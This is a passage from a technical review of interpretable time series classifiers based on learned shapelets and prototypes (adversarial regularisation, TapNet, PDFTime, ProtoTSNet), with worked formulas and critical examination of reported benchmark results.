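*Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization* encourages shapelets to resemble the data by training a second network alongside the classifier. The classifier is a small convolutional network (CNN) whose kernels serve as shapelets. Its convolution feeds into a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, then max pooling over time, and then a linear layer with a softmax, which converts scores into class probabilities. For series of length *T*, the classifier has 20 shapelets per class at each of three lengths, 0.2*T*, 0.4*T* and 0.6*T*, so a two-class problem has 120 shapelets.

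The second network, the discriminator *D*, takes a short curve and outputs a score, which should be high for real segments and low for shapelets. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator is trained to distinguish a generator's output from real data. Here there is no generator, and the classifier's kernels take the place of its output.

Each epoch of training has three stages. It begins with 15 batches of training series, which update the whole classifier, shapelets included, to lower the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Next, 20 batches update the discriminator to lower

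L_D = mean D(s) − mean D(x) + λ · mean (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

where *s* is a shapelet, *x* a randomly chosen real segment and *x̂* a random mixture of the two. The difference between the first two terms falls as real segments score higher than shapelets. The last term keeps the slope of *D* close to 1 between the two groups, which helps to give the shapelets a clear direction to move in. Finally, 17 batches update only the shapelets, to lower

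L_S = −mean D(s)

This moves the shapelets towards curves that the discriminator scores as real. The next epoch's classification updates may pull them away again, but over 8,000 epochs the two kinds of update should reach a compromise. At epoch 20, a shapelet trained on the UCR dataset Wine looks very different from any real segment. By the end of training, it looks realistic, and both the classification loss and the discriminator's loss are close to zero.

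The discriminator receives segments from all classes and positions mixed together, so it tests whether a shapelet resembles some real segment, not whether it resembles a characteristic segment of the class it supports. A copy of an uninformative stretch of baseline would pass this test.

On 85 UCR datasets, the regularised network's mean accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.77 for Learning Time-Series Shapelets and 0.80 for the same CNN without the discriminator. The paper mostly discusses the first comparison and calls the trade-off satisfactory. But the plain CNN is the better control because it differs from the regularised network only in lacking the discriminator, and the comparison with it shows that regularisation lowered mean accuracy by about four percentage points.

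Results on six of the datasets show why the choice of control matters:

| Dataset | Learning Time-Series Shapelets (%) | Regularised CNN (%) | Plain CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HandOutlines | 48.1 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| NonInvasiveFatalECGThorax1 | 25.9 | 81.4 | 94.4 |
| OliveOil | 16.7 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| ShapeletSim | 95.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 66.4 | 51.7 | 70.4 |
| Adiac | 52.2 | 39.9 | 76.7 |

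The paper attributes the gains in the top three rows to the regularisation, but the plain CNN scores even higher on all three. The older method's scores on HandOutlines (two classes) and OliveOil (four) are no better than guessing, so its training probably failed there. The discriminator seems responsible for the losses on SmallKitchenAppliances and Adiac, where removing it recovers 19 and 37 points. Both CNNs do badly on ShapeletSim, the artificial set with shapes hidden in noise, so the discriminator can't be the cause there.

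The evidence that the shapelets became more interpretable consists of plots, with no test of whether users understood the model better. For nine datasets, the paper overlays the three most discriminative shapelets on the best-matching training series, and the regularised shapelets follow the series more closely. In similar plots, the plain CNN's shapelets look as unrealistic as those from Learning Time-Series Shapelets, which is decent evidence that the discriminator made the difference.

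In *Adversarial Regularization for Explainable-by-Design Time Series Classification*, Wang, Emonet and colleagues (2020) later measured this resemblance as the Euclidean distance from each shapelet to the closest segment in the dataset, averaged over all shapelets. The regularised network had a smaller average distance than Learning Time-Series Shapelets on 48 datasets and a larger one on 33, with 4 ties. This advantage is statistically significant but more modest than the plots suggest. The regularised network was more accurate on 27 datasets, less accurate on 57 and tied on 1.

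Ma and colleagues used a discriminator in a different design, where a generator network produces new shapelets for each input. They argue that fixed shapelets can't adapt to deformed patterns, and Lee and colleagues similarly object that shapelets shared across a dataset often fit individual series badly. But shapelets generated for each input can fit too well. Ma and colleagues point out that if each were an exact copy of a segment of the input, every distance would be zero and the classifier would have no information to separate the classes. The classification therefore depends on the remaining mismatch, which is left out of a figure that shows how well the shapelets match the series.

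The adversarial term didn't reduce accuracy in this design. On the 26 datasets that Ma and colleagues report in detail, the full model was more accurate than a version without the term on 18 and less accurate on 4, with an average gain of about 0.7 percentage points. Whether making shapelets realistic lowers accuracy therefore seems to depend on the rest of the model.

### Generalised Interpretable Shapelets

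*Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series* proposes a simpler constraint, a single extra term in the loss. It also redefines the shapelet. The usual distance needs measurements at regular intervals with none missing. This method joins the available measurements with straight lines, so the series becomes a continuous path *f*(*t*) with a value at every moment.

The shapelet *w* is a continuous path too, stretched to a length *S* that training can adjust. With an ordinary shapelet, *S* is a whole number of points, and the only way to choose it is to train a model for each candidate length. The distance becomes

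σ(f, w) = min over u of ( ∫₀ˢ ‖A(f(u + t) − w(t/S))‖² dt )^½

where *u* is the starting time of the window and *A* multiplies each channel by a learned weight. (The framework allows other measures of discrepancy as well.) The extra term in the loss is

γ · Σₖ minₙ σ(fₙ, wₖ)

which adds up each shapelet's distance to its nearest training series. In the example of the peaks, that distance is 8 for the shapelet at height 10 and 0 for one at height 2. Because of the minimum, each shapelet has to resemble only one training series, which is close in spirit to cutting it from that series. As with the discriminator, the series can belong to any class.

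The classifier is linear in the logarithms of the distances, which also favours shapelets that resemble the data. A shapelet at height 10 has distances of 9 and 8 to the two classes, and their logarithms differ by only 0.12. A shapelet at height 2.1 has distances of 1.1 and 0.1, and their logarithms differ by 2.4. With logarithms, the realistic shapelet separates the classes more strongly.

However, the penalty can fall without the shapelets becoming any more like the data. Halving every weight in *A* halves all the distances, and therefore the penalty, but only subtracts the same constant from each logarithm. A linear classifier with an intercept can cancel that constant exactly, so the predictions stay the same. A small penalty alone therefore doesn't prove that the shapelets resemble the data. Those plotted in the paper do, so training evidently didn't lower the penalty only by shrinking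 the weights.

The penalty was also light. The experimenters started its weight γ at 10⁻³ and lowered it until test accuracy stopped improving, at 10⁻⁴, so that interpretability wouldn't compromise performance. The test accuracies are therefore probably slightly optimistic, since the test data were also used to choose γ.

The clearest result comes from PenDigits, a set of handwritten digits recorded as eight pen positions each. The generalised method and ordinary learned shapelets were about equally accurate, at 97.3 and 97.5 per cent, but their most important shapelets looked nothing alike. With the ordinary method, the digits 0 and 1 had the same top shapelet, and for five of the ten digits the top shapelet was closest to a training example of some other digit. Apart from those for 3 and 4, the ordinary method's top shapelets looked like little more than noise. With the generalised method,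 every digit had its own top shapelet, and each was close to an example of the right digit. The shapelets for 5 and 6 look almost the same on paper but run in opposite directions, because people tend to draw the bottom loop of a 5 one way and that of a 6 the other.

The experiments covered nine of the 30 UEA datasets. The generalised method came within one standard deviation of the best score on seven of them, and the ordinary method on three. The difference was much larger on Speech Commands, a set of one-second recordings of ten spoken words, where the generalised method scored 91.9 per cent and the ordinary method 44.8 per cent. Both methods used the same 40 frequency-based features. The shapelets can be turned back into rough audio, and the one most strongly associated with "left" sounds like "eft".

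With 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the data missing from three datasets, models that learned shapelet lengths starting from the worst length in a search did about as well as models fixed at the best length.

These comparisons change several things at once, including the channel weights, the adjustable lengths and the penalty, and none of the experiments removes only the penalty. It is therefore unclear how much of the striking improvement in the PenDigits shapelets came from the penalty. The channel weights also affect how to read the plots. In Speech Commands, the model learned relatively large weights for the first 15 features and far smaller ones for the other 25, so how closely a shapelet resembles the data in those 25 features has little effect on its distance.

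### From a realistic shapelet to an explanation

How closely a learned curve resembles the data can change without any change in the model's behaviour. In the CNN above, multiplying a kernel and its bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same, because the ReLU and max pooling preserve the factor of 10 and the smaller weights cancel it. The original kernel may closely match a heartbeat when plotted over it, while the enlarged one is far too tall. Both networks make the same decisions for the same reasons, so a closer visual match doesn't by itself make a plot a more faithful explanation.

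A realistic shapelet may also contribute almost nothing. *Learning Interpretable Shapelets* acknowledges this and warns that it would be misleading to look at a random shapelet, which might resemble the series and be useless for classifying it. The paper therefore ranks the shapelets for each series by

P(s) = Σⱼ (aₛ · (wₛⱼ − maxᵢ wₛᵢ))²

where aₛ is the activation of shapelet *s*, meaning its largest response anywhere in the series, and wₛⱼ is its weight for class *j*. Subtracting the largest weight makes sense because a softmax depends only on differences between class scores, and a shapelet with equal weights for all classes should count for nothing.

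In an example with two classes and two shapelets, the first shapelet has an activation of 2 and weights of 0.5 for class 1 and −0.1 for class 2, so P = (2 × 0.6)² = 1.44. The second has an activation of 3 and weights of 0.2 and 0.5, so P = (3 × (−0.3))² = 0.81. Both would appear in a list of important shapelets, but the first increases class 1's lead by 1.2 and the second reduces it by 0.9. Squaring removes the sign, so a user can't tell from P which shapelet supports the prediction and which opposes it.

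The formula has other limitations. A shapelet with no response has an activation of zero and therefore a rank of zero, even if its absence is the reason another class scored lower. A shapelet that responds equally to every series can rank high even though it acts as a constant. With many classes, the sum may give a high rank to a shapelet that separates two classes that were both unlikely to be predicted. The ranking also doesn't show what share of the total the top three shapelets account for.

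It may also have biased the visual comparison with Learning Time-Series Shapelets, whose features are distances. If the activation in the formula is that distance, the highest-ranked shapelets tend to be those far from the series, whereas in the CNN they tend to be those with a strong response. The later paper avoids this problem by averaging over all shapelets.

Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with the gradient of the class output with respect to each activation, and listed positive and negative contributions separately. This restores the sign but drops the size of the activation. If the output is the softmax probability yᵪ of class *c*, the gradient for shapelet *s* is

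yᵪ · (wₛᵪ − Σⱼ yⱼwₛⱼ)

which depends on the series only through the class probabilities. Two shapelets with the same weights get the same rank even if one matches the series closely and the other hardly responds at all.

The number of shapelets is a greater obstacle for the user. For one series from the Car dataset, about 90 shapelets contributed positively and about 140 negatively, and the figure shows three of each. For one from DiatomSizeReduction, all 240 contributed positively, and the figure again shows three. The classes in that dataset differ only by small changes in the slope of a bump or the width of its plateau, and Wang and colleagues note that the network needs many shapelets to tell them apart. If the contributions were roughly equal, the three shown would account for just over one per cent of the total, so the figure would omit nearly everything that determined the class even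 if all three matched real segments exactly.

A shapelet can also be displayed at the wrong position. Wang and colleagues place each shapelet where its Euclidean distance to the series is smallest, because they think people understand that distance best. But the network uses the window with the largest dot product, which can be a different window if the signal's level or amplitude varies. A more realistic shapelet makes the overlay look more convincing, even when the score came from elsewhere in the series.

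One figure in the 2019 paper tests more than resemblance. It plots every HandOutlines series by its activations for the two shapelets that mattered most for one test series, and that series lands in a region occupied only by its own class. Those two activations are enough to classify this series, but the network had 118 other shapelets and may have used them too.

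## Prototypes that stand for whole series: autoencoders and attention

A prototype that represents a whole series as a latent point has no curve for the user to inspect, unlike a learned shapelet, which is a curve even when it resembles nothing in the data. The distance between an input and the prototype reflects the whole recording, so even an exact match doesn't show which heartbeat or second mattered.

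### An autoencoder with prototypes

An autoencoder is an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* trained together, with *g* learning to rebuild the input from the output of *f*. Li and colleagues (2018) added a layer of prototypes to an autoencoder for classifying images, and Gee and colleagues adopted this design for time series. The network measures the squared distance from the encoded series *f*(*x*) to each prototype, and fully connected layers turn these distances into class probabilities. The decoder makes the prototypes visible by turning each latent point *p* into a series *g*(*p*) that can be plotted, but it takes no part in the prediction.

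Training lowers a weighted sum of five terms:

E + λ_R · R + λ₁ · R₁ + λ₂ · R₂ + λ_d · PDL

E is the cross-entropy. R is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between each training input and its rebuilt version *g*(*f*(*x*)). The next two terms tie the *m* prototypes to the *n* training series:

R₁ = (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖pⱼ − f(xᵢ)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

R₁ is small when every prototype lies close to some training series, and R₂ is small when every training series lies close to some prototype. Suppose the latent space has one dimension, three training series lie at 0, 1 and 5, and one prototype sits at 0.5. The position of a second prototype then determines both terms:

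| Second prototype | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| at 9 | 8.13 | 5.50 |
| at 0 | 0.13 | 6.83 |
| at 5 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Placing the prototype at 0 would satisfy R₁ alone, but the series at 5 would then have no prototype nearby. Adding R₂ makes 5 the better position. Neither term forces a prototype to coincide with a training series, so the decoder may have to decode a point that matches no real recording.

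The reconstruction error also affects classification indirectly. The encoder has to keep whatever the decoder needs to reconstruct the input, including details irrelevant to the class, and those details affect the distances to the prototypes.

The last term is Gee and colleagues' own addition, a diversity penalty that should keep the prototypes apart:

PDL = 1 / (log((1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ₍ᵢ>ⱼ₎ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²) + ε)

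The formula takes the squared distance from each prototype to the nearest prototype later in the list. It averages these squared distances and takes the reciprocal of the average's natural logarithm, with a small ε for numerical stability. An average of 10 gives a penalty of 0.43, an average of 100 gives 0.22, and an average of 10,000 still gives 0.11. Without the logarithm, the penalty would shrink toward zero much faster as the prototypes moved apart.

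Because the formula uses an average, it can fail to penalize near-duplicates. Three prototypes at 0, 3 and 10 on a line have a penalty of 0.34. Moving the middle one to 1 makes it almost a copy of the first, but the penalty falls to 0.30 because the gap on the other side grows from 7 to 9, and squaring gives larger gaps more weight. This may partly explain why Gee and colleagues saw the prototypes cluster again when they raised λ_d above 10,000. The penalty also turns negative if the average drops below 1, because the logarithm changes sign there, so tightly packed prototypes would get a lower loss than well-separated ones. The formula therefore makes sense only if latent distances stay well above that level.

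The diversity penalty in ProSeNet, the whole-series network for sequences, avoids both problems. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* defines it as the sum of max(0, d_min − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖)² over all pairs of prototypes, where d_min is a chosen threshold. Only pairs closer than the threshold add to the penalty, and larger distances between other pairs cannot offset it. With a threshold of 2, reducing a pair's distance from 3 to 1 raises this penalty from 0 to 1.

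### Heartbeats, breathing and speech as pictures

Gee and colleagues tested the design on recordings of preterm infants, whose hearts often slow down (bradycardia) and whose breathing often stops for seconds at a time (apnea). Part of the heart data came from a public database, and the rest came from one infant whom a hospital in Austin, Texas, monitored for about ten weeks. The ECG segments last 15 seconds, with the event in the middle. Of these, 1,039 are normal (over 100 beats a minute), 634 show mild bradycardia (80 to 100) and 438 show moderate or severe bradycardia (under 80). The breathing segments last 60 seconds and fall into three classes of similar size by the length of the pause: 1 to 3 seconds, 4 to 6 seconds, or longer.

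The labels are useful for judging explanations because they follow from a simple measurement, the interval between two peaks. The boundary between mild and moderate bradycardia, 80 beats a minute, corresponds to an interval of 0.75 seconds, a twentieth of the segment's width. A faithful explanation should therefore lead the user to the interval between peaks, which similarity between two whole segments doesn't do by itself.

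Gee and colleagues drew each waveform as an image and trained the autoencoder on the pixels rather than the numerical measurements, to mimic what a clinician would see. They discarded waveforms without visible heartbeats or breaths, reasoning that even an expert could not evaluate them. Unlike squared error in voltage, squared error in pixels depends mostly on whether the lines overlap exactly and little on how far apart they are. If the decoder draws a thin flat line two pixels too high, no dark pixel is where it should be, and the error is the same as for a line twenty pixels too high.

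The diversity score is 1 if every prototype has a different training example as its nearest neighbour. With ten prototypes, it would be 0.82 if three pairs shared a neighbour.

| Weight of the penalty, λ_d | ECG accuracy (%) | ECG diversity | Breathing accuracy (%) | Breathing diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 ± 0.1 | 0.83 | 81.4 ± 3.6 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 92.7 ± 1.0 | 0.86 | 82.3 ± 3.8 | 0.94 |
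| 1,000 | 92.4 ± 1.3 | 0.87 | 77.1 ± 0.6 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 93.1 ± 0.4 | 0.90 | 80.2 ± 2.5 | 0.97 |

On the ECGs, the penalty raised diversity at every setting and accuracy by up to one percentage point. On the breathing data, the best setting raised accuracy by 0.9 points, far less than the variation between runs, and the other two settings lowered it. Gee and colleagues describe the breathing model as both more accurate and perfectly diverse, but the row in their table with perfect diversity has the lowest accuracy. They also chose the training epoch by its accuracy on the test data, so all the accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

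The speech data consist of 2,000 clips in which four people say each digit from 0 to 9 fifty times. One task was to identify the speaker, using four prototypes, and the other was to identify the digit within one speaker's clips, using ten. Accuracy was similar to or slightly better than without the penalty, depending on λ_d. Setting λ_d to 500 increased diversity on all the speech tasks.

Some of the ECG prototypes look informative. Two of them belong to the moderate or severe class. In one, the beats get gradually further apart, and the other has a single sudden pause. A clinician would recognise both patterns. But Gee and colleagues also noticed that segments close together in latent space tend to have similarly shaped heartbeats, even when their heart rates and class labels differ. This would be expected if the encoder has to preserve beat shape for the decoder, but it makes the explanation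 ambiguous. When a recording lands near the prototype with the sudden pause, the user will naturally assume the pause is the reason, though the resemblance may lie in the shape of the beats. Gee and colleagues call the prototypes faithful explanations, but they didn't try, for example, lengthening one interval in a recording to see whether its distances to the prototypes changed accordingly.

The position of the prototypes also affects how useful the explanations are. Handwritten digits form separate clusters in latent space, and the original design's prototypes spread out over them. Gee and colleagues found that when classes overlap, as the degrees of bradycardia do, the prototypes move towards the edge of the data and become extreme cases, which they call archetypes. The network may then explain a recording at 81 beats a minute by comparing it with a normal heart and a very slow one. Both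 comparisons could be accurate but do little to explain the borderline decision.

The diversity penalty should counteract this drift, but its formula doesn't refer to the region where classes overlap, and two prototypes at opposite extremes would satisfy it. The evidence that it works is that the prototypes cover more of the data in maps of the latent space, and that the model assigns more prototypes to the classes that are hard to tell apart, especially the mild class. Even with the penalty, both ECG models often confused mild with moderate or severe bradycardia.

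The decoder drew the prototypes almost perfectly when there were few of them, but accuracy suffered. Using many prototypes raised accuracy but made the drawings noisy and harder to read.

ProSeNet does not use a decoder. It classified about 21,000 test heartbeats into five groups with 97.7 per cent accuracy, against 98.0 per cent for a recurrent network without prototypes, but its average precision was further behind (85.0 against 90.0). Two cardiologists confirmed that its heartbeat prototypes were meaningful, which is evidence that the prototypes are plausible but not that they faithfully reflect how the network classifies.

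### TapNet's weighted average of training series

An autoencoder's prototypes are vectors that training can move anywhere, whereas a prototypical network computes its prototypes from the training data. In the basic version, described in *Label-efficient Time Series Representation Learning* (2023), each class's prototype is the mean of its training examples' latent vectors. In *TapNet*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) replaced the plain mean with a weighted one. They wanted a network that could learn from small training sets, and interpretability was a secondary concern.

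TapNet first sorts the channels of a multivariate series into random groups to learn from combinations of channels. With *m* channels and *g* groups, each group gets ⌊αm/g⌋ channels, where α controls the overlap and the brackets mean rounding down. Zhang and colleagues give an example with six channels, three groups and α = 1.5, so each group has three channels: (4, 5, 2), (1, 2, 6) and (3, 6, 4). Channels 2, 4 and 6 each appear twice. TapNet draws each group independently, so with these settings any given channel has a one in eight chance of being in no group.

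Three convolutional layers then process each group. The first has separate weights for each group, and the other two use the same weights for all groups. By default, the last layer produces 128 features at each time step, and the network averages each feature over time (global average pooling), which leaves 128 numbers per group. In parallel, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a series step by step and carries information forward, processes all the original channels and contributes another 128 numbers. With three groups, the total is 512 numbers. Two fully connected layers turn them into the embedding, the latent vector that represents the series.

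The averaging discards most of the information about time. A feature with responses (0, 6, 0, 0) has an average of 1.5, and so does one with responses (0, 0, 0, 6) or 1.5 at every step. When a shapelet model keeps the smallest distance, we can find the window where it occurred, but an average has no such window. The LSTM processes the series in order, so timing can still affect the embedding, but no part of the embedding corresponds to a particular moment.

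The attention mechanism comes next. Let H_k be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings of the training series in class *k*. TapNet computes one weight for each of them:

A_k = softmax(w_kᵀ tanh(V_k H_kᵀ))

The vector w_k and the matrix V_k are learned separately for each class. The softmax makes the weights positive and lets them add up to 1. The class prototype is the weighted average of the embeddings:

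c_k = Σᵢ A_k,ᵢ H_k,ᵢ

For a new series with embedding *x*, the probability of class *k* depends on its squared Euclidean distance from each prototype:

P(k | x) = e^(−‖x − c_k‖²) / Σⱼ e^(−‖x − c_j‖²)

Suppose a class has two training series, with embeddings (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the attention mechanism gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The prototype is then (1, 0), which is not the embedding of either training series. A new series has the embedding (1, 1), and the prototype of a rival class lies at (3, 1). The squared distances from the new series to the two prototypes are 1 and 4, so the first class gets a probability of e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.95. With a plain mean, the first class's prototype would be at (2, 0) and the probability would be 0.88.

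Although (1, 0) isn't a real series, the prediction can be traced back to real ones exactly. Because the weights add up to 1, algebra gives

‖x − c‖² = Σᵢ Aᵢ ‖x − hᵢ‖² − Σᵢ Aᵢ ‖hᵢ − c‖²

where hᵢ is the embedding of training series *i*. In the example, the new series has squared distances of 2 and 10 from the two training series. Their weighted average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, and subtracting the last sum, which is 3, gives 1 as before. The last sum is the same for every input. TapNet therefore scores a class by how close the input is to each of its training series, with the attention weights as their shares of the vote. A user could ask for the training series with the largest weights and know that the model really uses them in those proportions. This works best for small classes. On CharacterTrajectories, a set of pen movements, each class has about 71 training series, and a few of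 them may account for only a small part of the total.

TapNet's attention weights apply to training series. A training recording with a weight of 0.75 contributes three times as much to the prototype as one with a weight of 0.25. The weights are the same for every new input, and they don't show when in the input the evidence occurred. In many other networks, attention weights apply to time steps, so a weight of 0.7 on seconds 2 to 4 means that those seconds supplied most of the features passed on. Małkus and colleagues describe one such classifier for multivariate series, LAXCAT, which has one attention mechanism for channels and another for time intervals.

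Zhang and colleagues also built a version that uses unlabelled series, usually from the test set. It computes a second set of attention weights over the unlabelled embeddings and averages the two sets. Since each set adds up to 1, the unlabelled series always supply half of every prototype, whether or not any of them belong to the class. On Handwriting, with 150 training and 850 test series, this raised accuracy from 35.7 to 38.8 per cent. However, using unlabelled series makes the prototypes harder to use as explanations, since half of each one comes from series whose class is unconfirmed.

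### Reruns of TapNet

Zhang and colleagues compared TapNet with eight other methods and reported an average rank of 1.15, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset. The runner-up, WEASEL+MUSE, which counts short symbolic "words" in the series, averaged 3.23. The paper mentions 18 datasets from the UEA archive, but its results table lists 15. TapNet came first or tied for first on 12 of them.

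Pasos Ruiz and colleagues ran the same code on the 26 UEA datasets whose series all have equal length, and it ran out of memory on three. On the 21 datasets that all twelve methods in their comparison completed, TapNet was "very much in the middle of the pack" and no better than nearest-neighbour classifiers with dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that can stretch or compress the time axis. They also say that TapNet and the other deep network in the comparison occasionally fail completely.

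Both studies report results for eleven of the same datasets. TapNet's mean accuracy on these was 69.3 per cent in the original paper and 63.2 in the rerun. The rerun was lower on seven, higher on three and equal on one. Six of the eleven illustrate the range:

| Dataset | Zhang and colleagues (%) | Pasos Ruiz and colleagues (%) | Always guessing the largest class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PenDigits | 98.0 | 85.6 | 10.4 |
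| NATOPS | 93.9 | 81.1 | 16.7 |
| Heartbeat | 75.1 | 79.0 | 72.2 |
| SelfRegulationSCP2 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| StandWalkJump | 40.0 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| AtrialFibrillation | 33.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 |

The large drop on StandWalkJump amounts to only four of 15 test series. The drop on PenDigits is more worrying because its test set has 3,498 series. Different settings or random channel groups could be the cause, but neither study tests this.

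TapNet's original ranking also depends a good deal on datasets where there may be little to learn. Pasos Ruiz and colleagues list six on which few classifiers, if any, do better than always guessing the largest class, though they are less sure about StandWalkJump. Five of the six appear in Zhang and colleagues' table, and they account for five of TapNet's twelve first places, counting ties.

Using an extended version of the benchmark, *The great multivariate time series classification bake off* (Ruiz, Flynn and colleagues, 2020) recommends ROCKET, which has no prototypes, as the first choice because of its accuracy and speed.

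*TEST* (2023), which presents a method for applying language models to time series, includes TapNet in its comparison, but the TapNet figures for ArticularyWordRecognition, AtrialFibrillation, BasicMotions and CharacterTrajectories match the original ones to three decimals. They were probably copied, so they don't count as independent confirmation. The *TapNetRegressor* classes in the Python libraries aeon and sktime, which adapt TapNet to predict a number instead of a class, lack its central idea. According to their documentation, neither implements the distance-based loss or the attention for each class, so their results would be evidence about the encoder but not about the prototypes.

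### PDFTime and the claim of a lossless link

Recent work makes stronger claims for whole-series prototypes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*, introduce PDFTime, which combines a convolutional encoder and a transformer with several prototypes per class. It scores class *c* by

s_c = log Σₖ e^(sim(z, p_k)/T)

where *z* is the embedding of the input, the sum runs over the class's prototypes, and sim is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The temperature *T* controls how much the best match dominates. If an input has similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 to a class's three prototypes, the best one contributes 48 per cent of the sum at T = 1 and over 99 per cent at T = 0.1. Displaying only the best match is therefore a fair summary at the lower temperature but leaves out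 half the score at the higher one.

Gradient descent does not change the prototypes. Each training batch moves them a little towards a weighted average of the embeddings in their class:

p ← γ · p + (1 − γ) · p̃

Here p̃ is the average for the batch. With γ = 0.99, the prototype moves one per cent of the way towards p̃ at each step. As in TapNet, the prototype is a blend of many series and need not match any of them.

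PDFTime averaged 78.3 per cent accuracy on ten UEA datasets. Replacing its prototypes with an ordinary linear output layer lowered this to 75.4 per cent, so the prototypes seem to help there. On the UCR archive it averaged 94.6 per cent and had the best score on 80 of 128 datasets, but that comparison is doubtful because the figures probably come from different splits of the data. The paper took its competitors' results from earlier publications and lists SoftShape at 93.3 per cent, whereas Lee and colleagues measured 84.0 per cent when they retrained it. PDFTime's own score on OliveOil, 41.66 per cent, would mean 12.5 correct answers out of the 30 series in the standard test set.

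As for interpretability, the paper describes a "coarse-to-fine reasoning path" through two levels of prototypes, with two per class at one level and three at the other. But PDFTime uses only the final level to make predictions. The other level only affects training, so an explanation that shows both levels would include a step that the model doesn't take.

Song and colleagues also claim "a direct and lossless link between latent reasoning and physical signals". This can't be literally true of the encoder. A series in EthanolConcentration has 3 channels of 1,751 points, or 5,253 numbers, and PDFTime compares vectors of 128 numbers, so many different signals must share an embedding. The paper plots prototypes as waveforms beside training series, but the architecture has no decoder, and the text doesn't explain how they obtained the waveforms. They describe the method more accurately in an appendix,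 where they list as a limitation that the extraction of features from the signal "remains implicit". The user can follow the calculation from embedding to class, but not the one from signal to embedding, which determines which signals the network treats as similar.

### Three ways to display a latent prototype

A decoder gives the most direct picture of a latent prototype, but it is trained to reconstruct real series, and training provides no correct output for the latent points between them. Suppose two training series are encoded at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and each has one spike, the first at second 3 and the other at second 7. For a prototype at (1, 0), a decoder might produce a spike at second 4, two faint spikes or a smooth hump. Any of these could look reasonable, and the user could not tell whether a real recording with that shape would be encoded near the prototype. ProSeNet does not use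 a decoder, partly because the decoded result may not be a meaningful sequence.

The nearest training series is real, but it lies at a different point from the prototype. For the prototype at (1, 0), the display would show the series at (0, 0). Inputs at (2, 0) and (1, 1) both have a squared distance of 1 from the prototype, so the model scores them as equally similar to it. Their squared distances from the displayed series are 4 and 2, so the user would see very different degrees of resemblance. If the classes overlap, the nearest series might also belong to another class. A display could reveal these problems by stating the series' label and its distance from the prototype. ProSeNet removes the gap by projection, which moves the prototype onto the real series.

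The remaining option is a map of the latent space. Researchers usually draw it with t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges points in two or three dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Gee and colleagues warn that only a point's nearness to its neighbours is informative, not its overall position on the map. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a t-SNE map of CharacterTrajectories that series from different classes are much farther apart than series from the same class. The map can't establish this, because t-SNE doesn't preserve the distances between clusters, though it may well be true of TapNet's 300-dimensional embeddings.

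The map may use a different similarity measure from the model. Gee and colleagues' network classifies by Euclidean distance, but they built their map from cosine similarities. The latent points (1, 0) and (10, 0) have the highest possible cosine similarity, so the map would tend to put them together, although their squared distance is 81. Gee and colleagues also computed three map dimensions but plotted only the second and third, so two points that coincide in the plot may be far apart in the first dimension.

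A map is still useful for finding classes that the network confuses. On Zhang and colleagues' map, classes 3 and 6 lie almost on top of each other, and TapNet misclassified some test series from each as the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting more training examples of both classes.

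## Prototypes tied to segments of training series

Segment-based networks keep a time axis in latent space, unlike networks with whole-series prototypes. The encoder turns the input into a sequence of feature vectors, and the network compares each prototype with stretches of that sequence, so every match has a position in time.

### ProtoTSNet from input to output

Małkus and colleagues designed ProtoTSNet for multivariate series, where some channels may contain only noise. ProtoTSNet makes 32 copies of the input and blanks out a random selection of channels in each, whereas an ordinary convolution would mix all the channels in its first layer. Each copy keeps ⌊r·d⌋ of the *d* channels, where *r* is a setting called the reception.

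A grouped convolution then acts as 32 small, separate encoders. Each one processes its own masked copy and outputs one number per time step, so a series of *T* steps becomes a 32-by-*T* table. A mixing layer then combines the groups by computing 32 new features at each time step, each a weighted sum of the 32 group outputs at that step.

A prototype is a latent table of 32 by *L*, where *L* is its length in time steps. The network slides it along the latent series and computes the squared distance to each window *z*. It converts the distances into similarities and keeps the largest:

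sim(p) = max over z of log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when a window matches exactly. A linear layer turns the similarities into class scores. Each prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own class and at −0.5 for every other class. The layer has no constant term, so only the similarities contribute to the scores.

Suppose classes A and B have one prototype each, and the input's closest windows are at squared distances of 0.1 from prototype A and 2 from prototype B. With ε = 0.0001, the similarities are log(1.1/0.1001) = 2.40 and log(3/2.0001) = 0.41. With the starting weights, class A scores 2.40 − 0.5 × 0.41 = 2.19 and class B scores 0.41 − 0.5 × 2.40 = −0.79. A softmax gives class A a probability of 0.95. Without the negative weights, the probability would be 0.88, so some of the model's confidence comes from prototype A lowering class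 B's score.

Because of the logarithm, the similarity rises faster as a match gets closer. Halving a squared distance of 2 raises the similarity by 0.29, while halving a squared distance of 0.1 raises it by 0.65.

### Training and projection

For the first 50 epochs, the encoder is trained as part of an autoencoder, whose decoder is then discarded. For the next 50 epochs, only the prototypes and the mixing layer are trained. Each of the four cycles that follow trains the encoder, mixing layer and prototypes together, then projects the prototypes onto real data, and finally trains only the last layer.

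In the joint stage, the loss adds two terms to the cross-entropy, along with a penalty on the mixing weights:

clustering = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over windows *z* of series *i* and prototypes *p* of its own class

separation = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over windows *z* of series *i* and prototypes *p* of other classes

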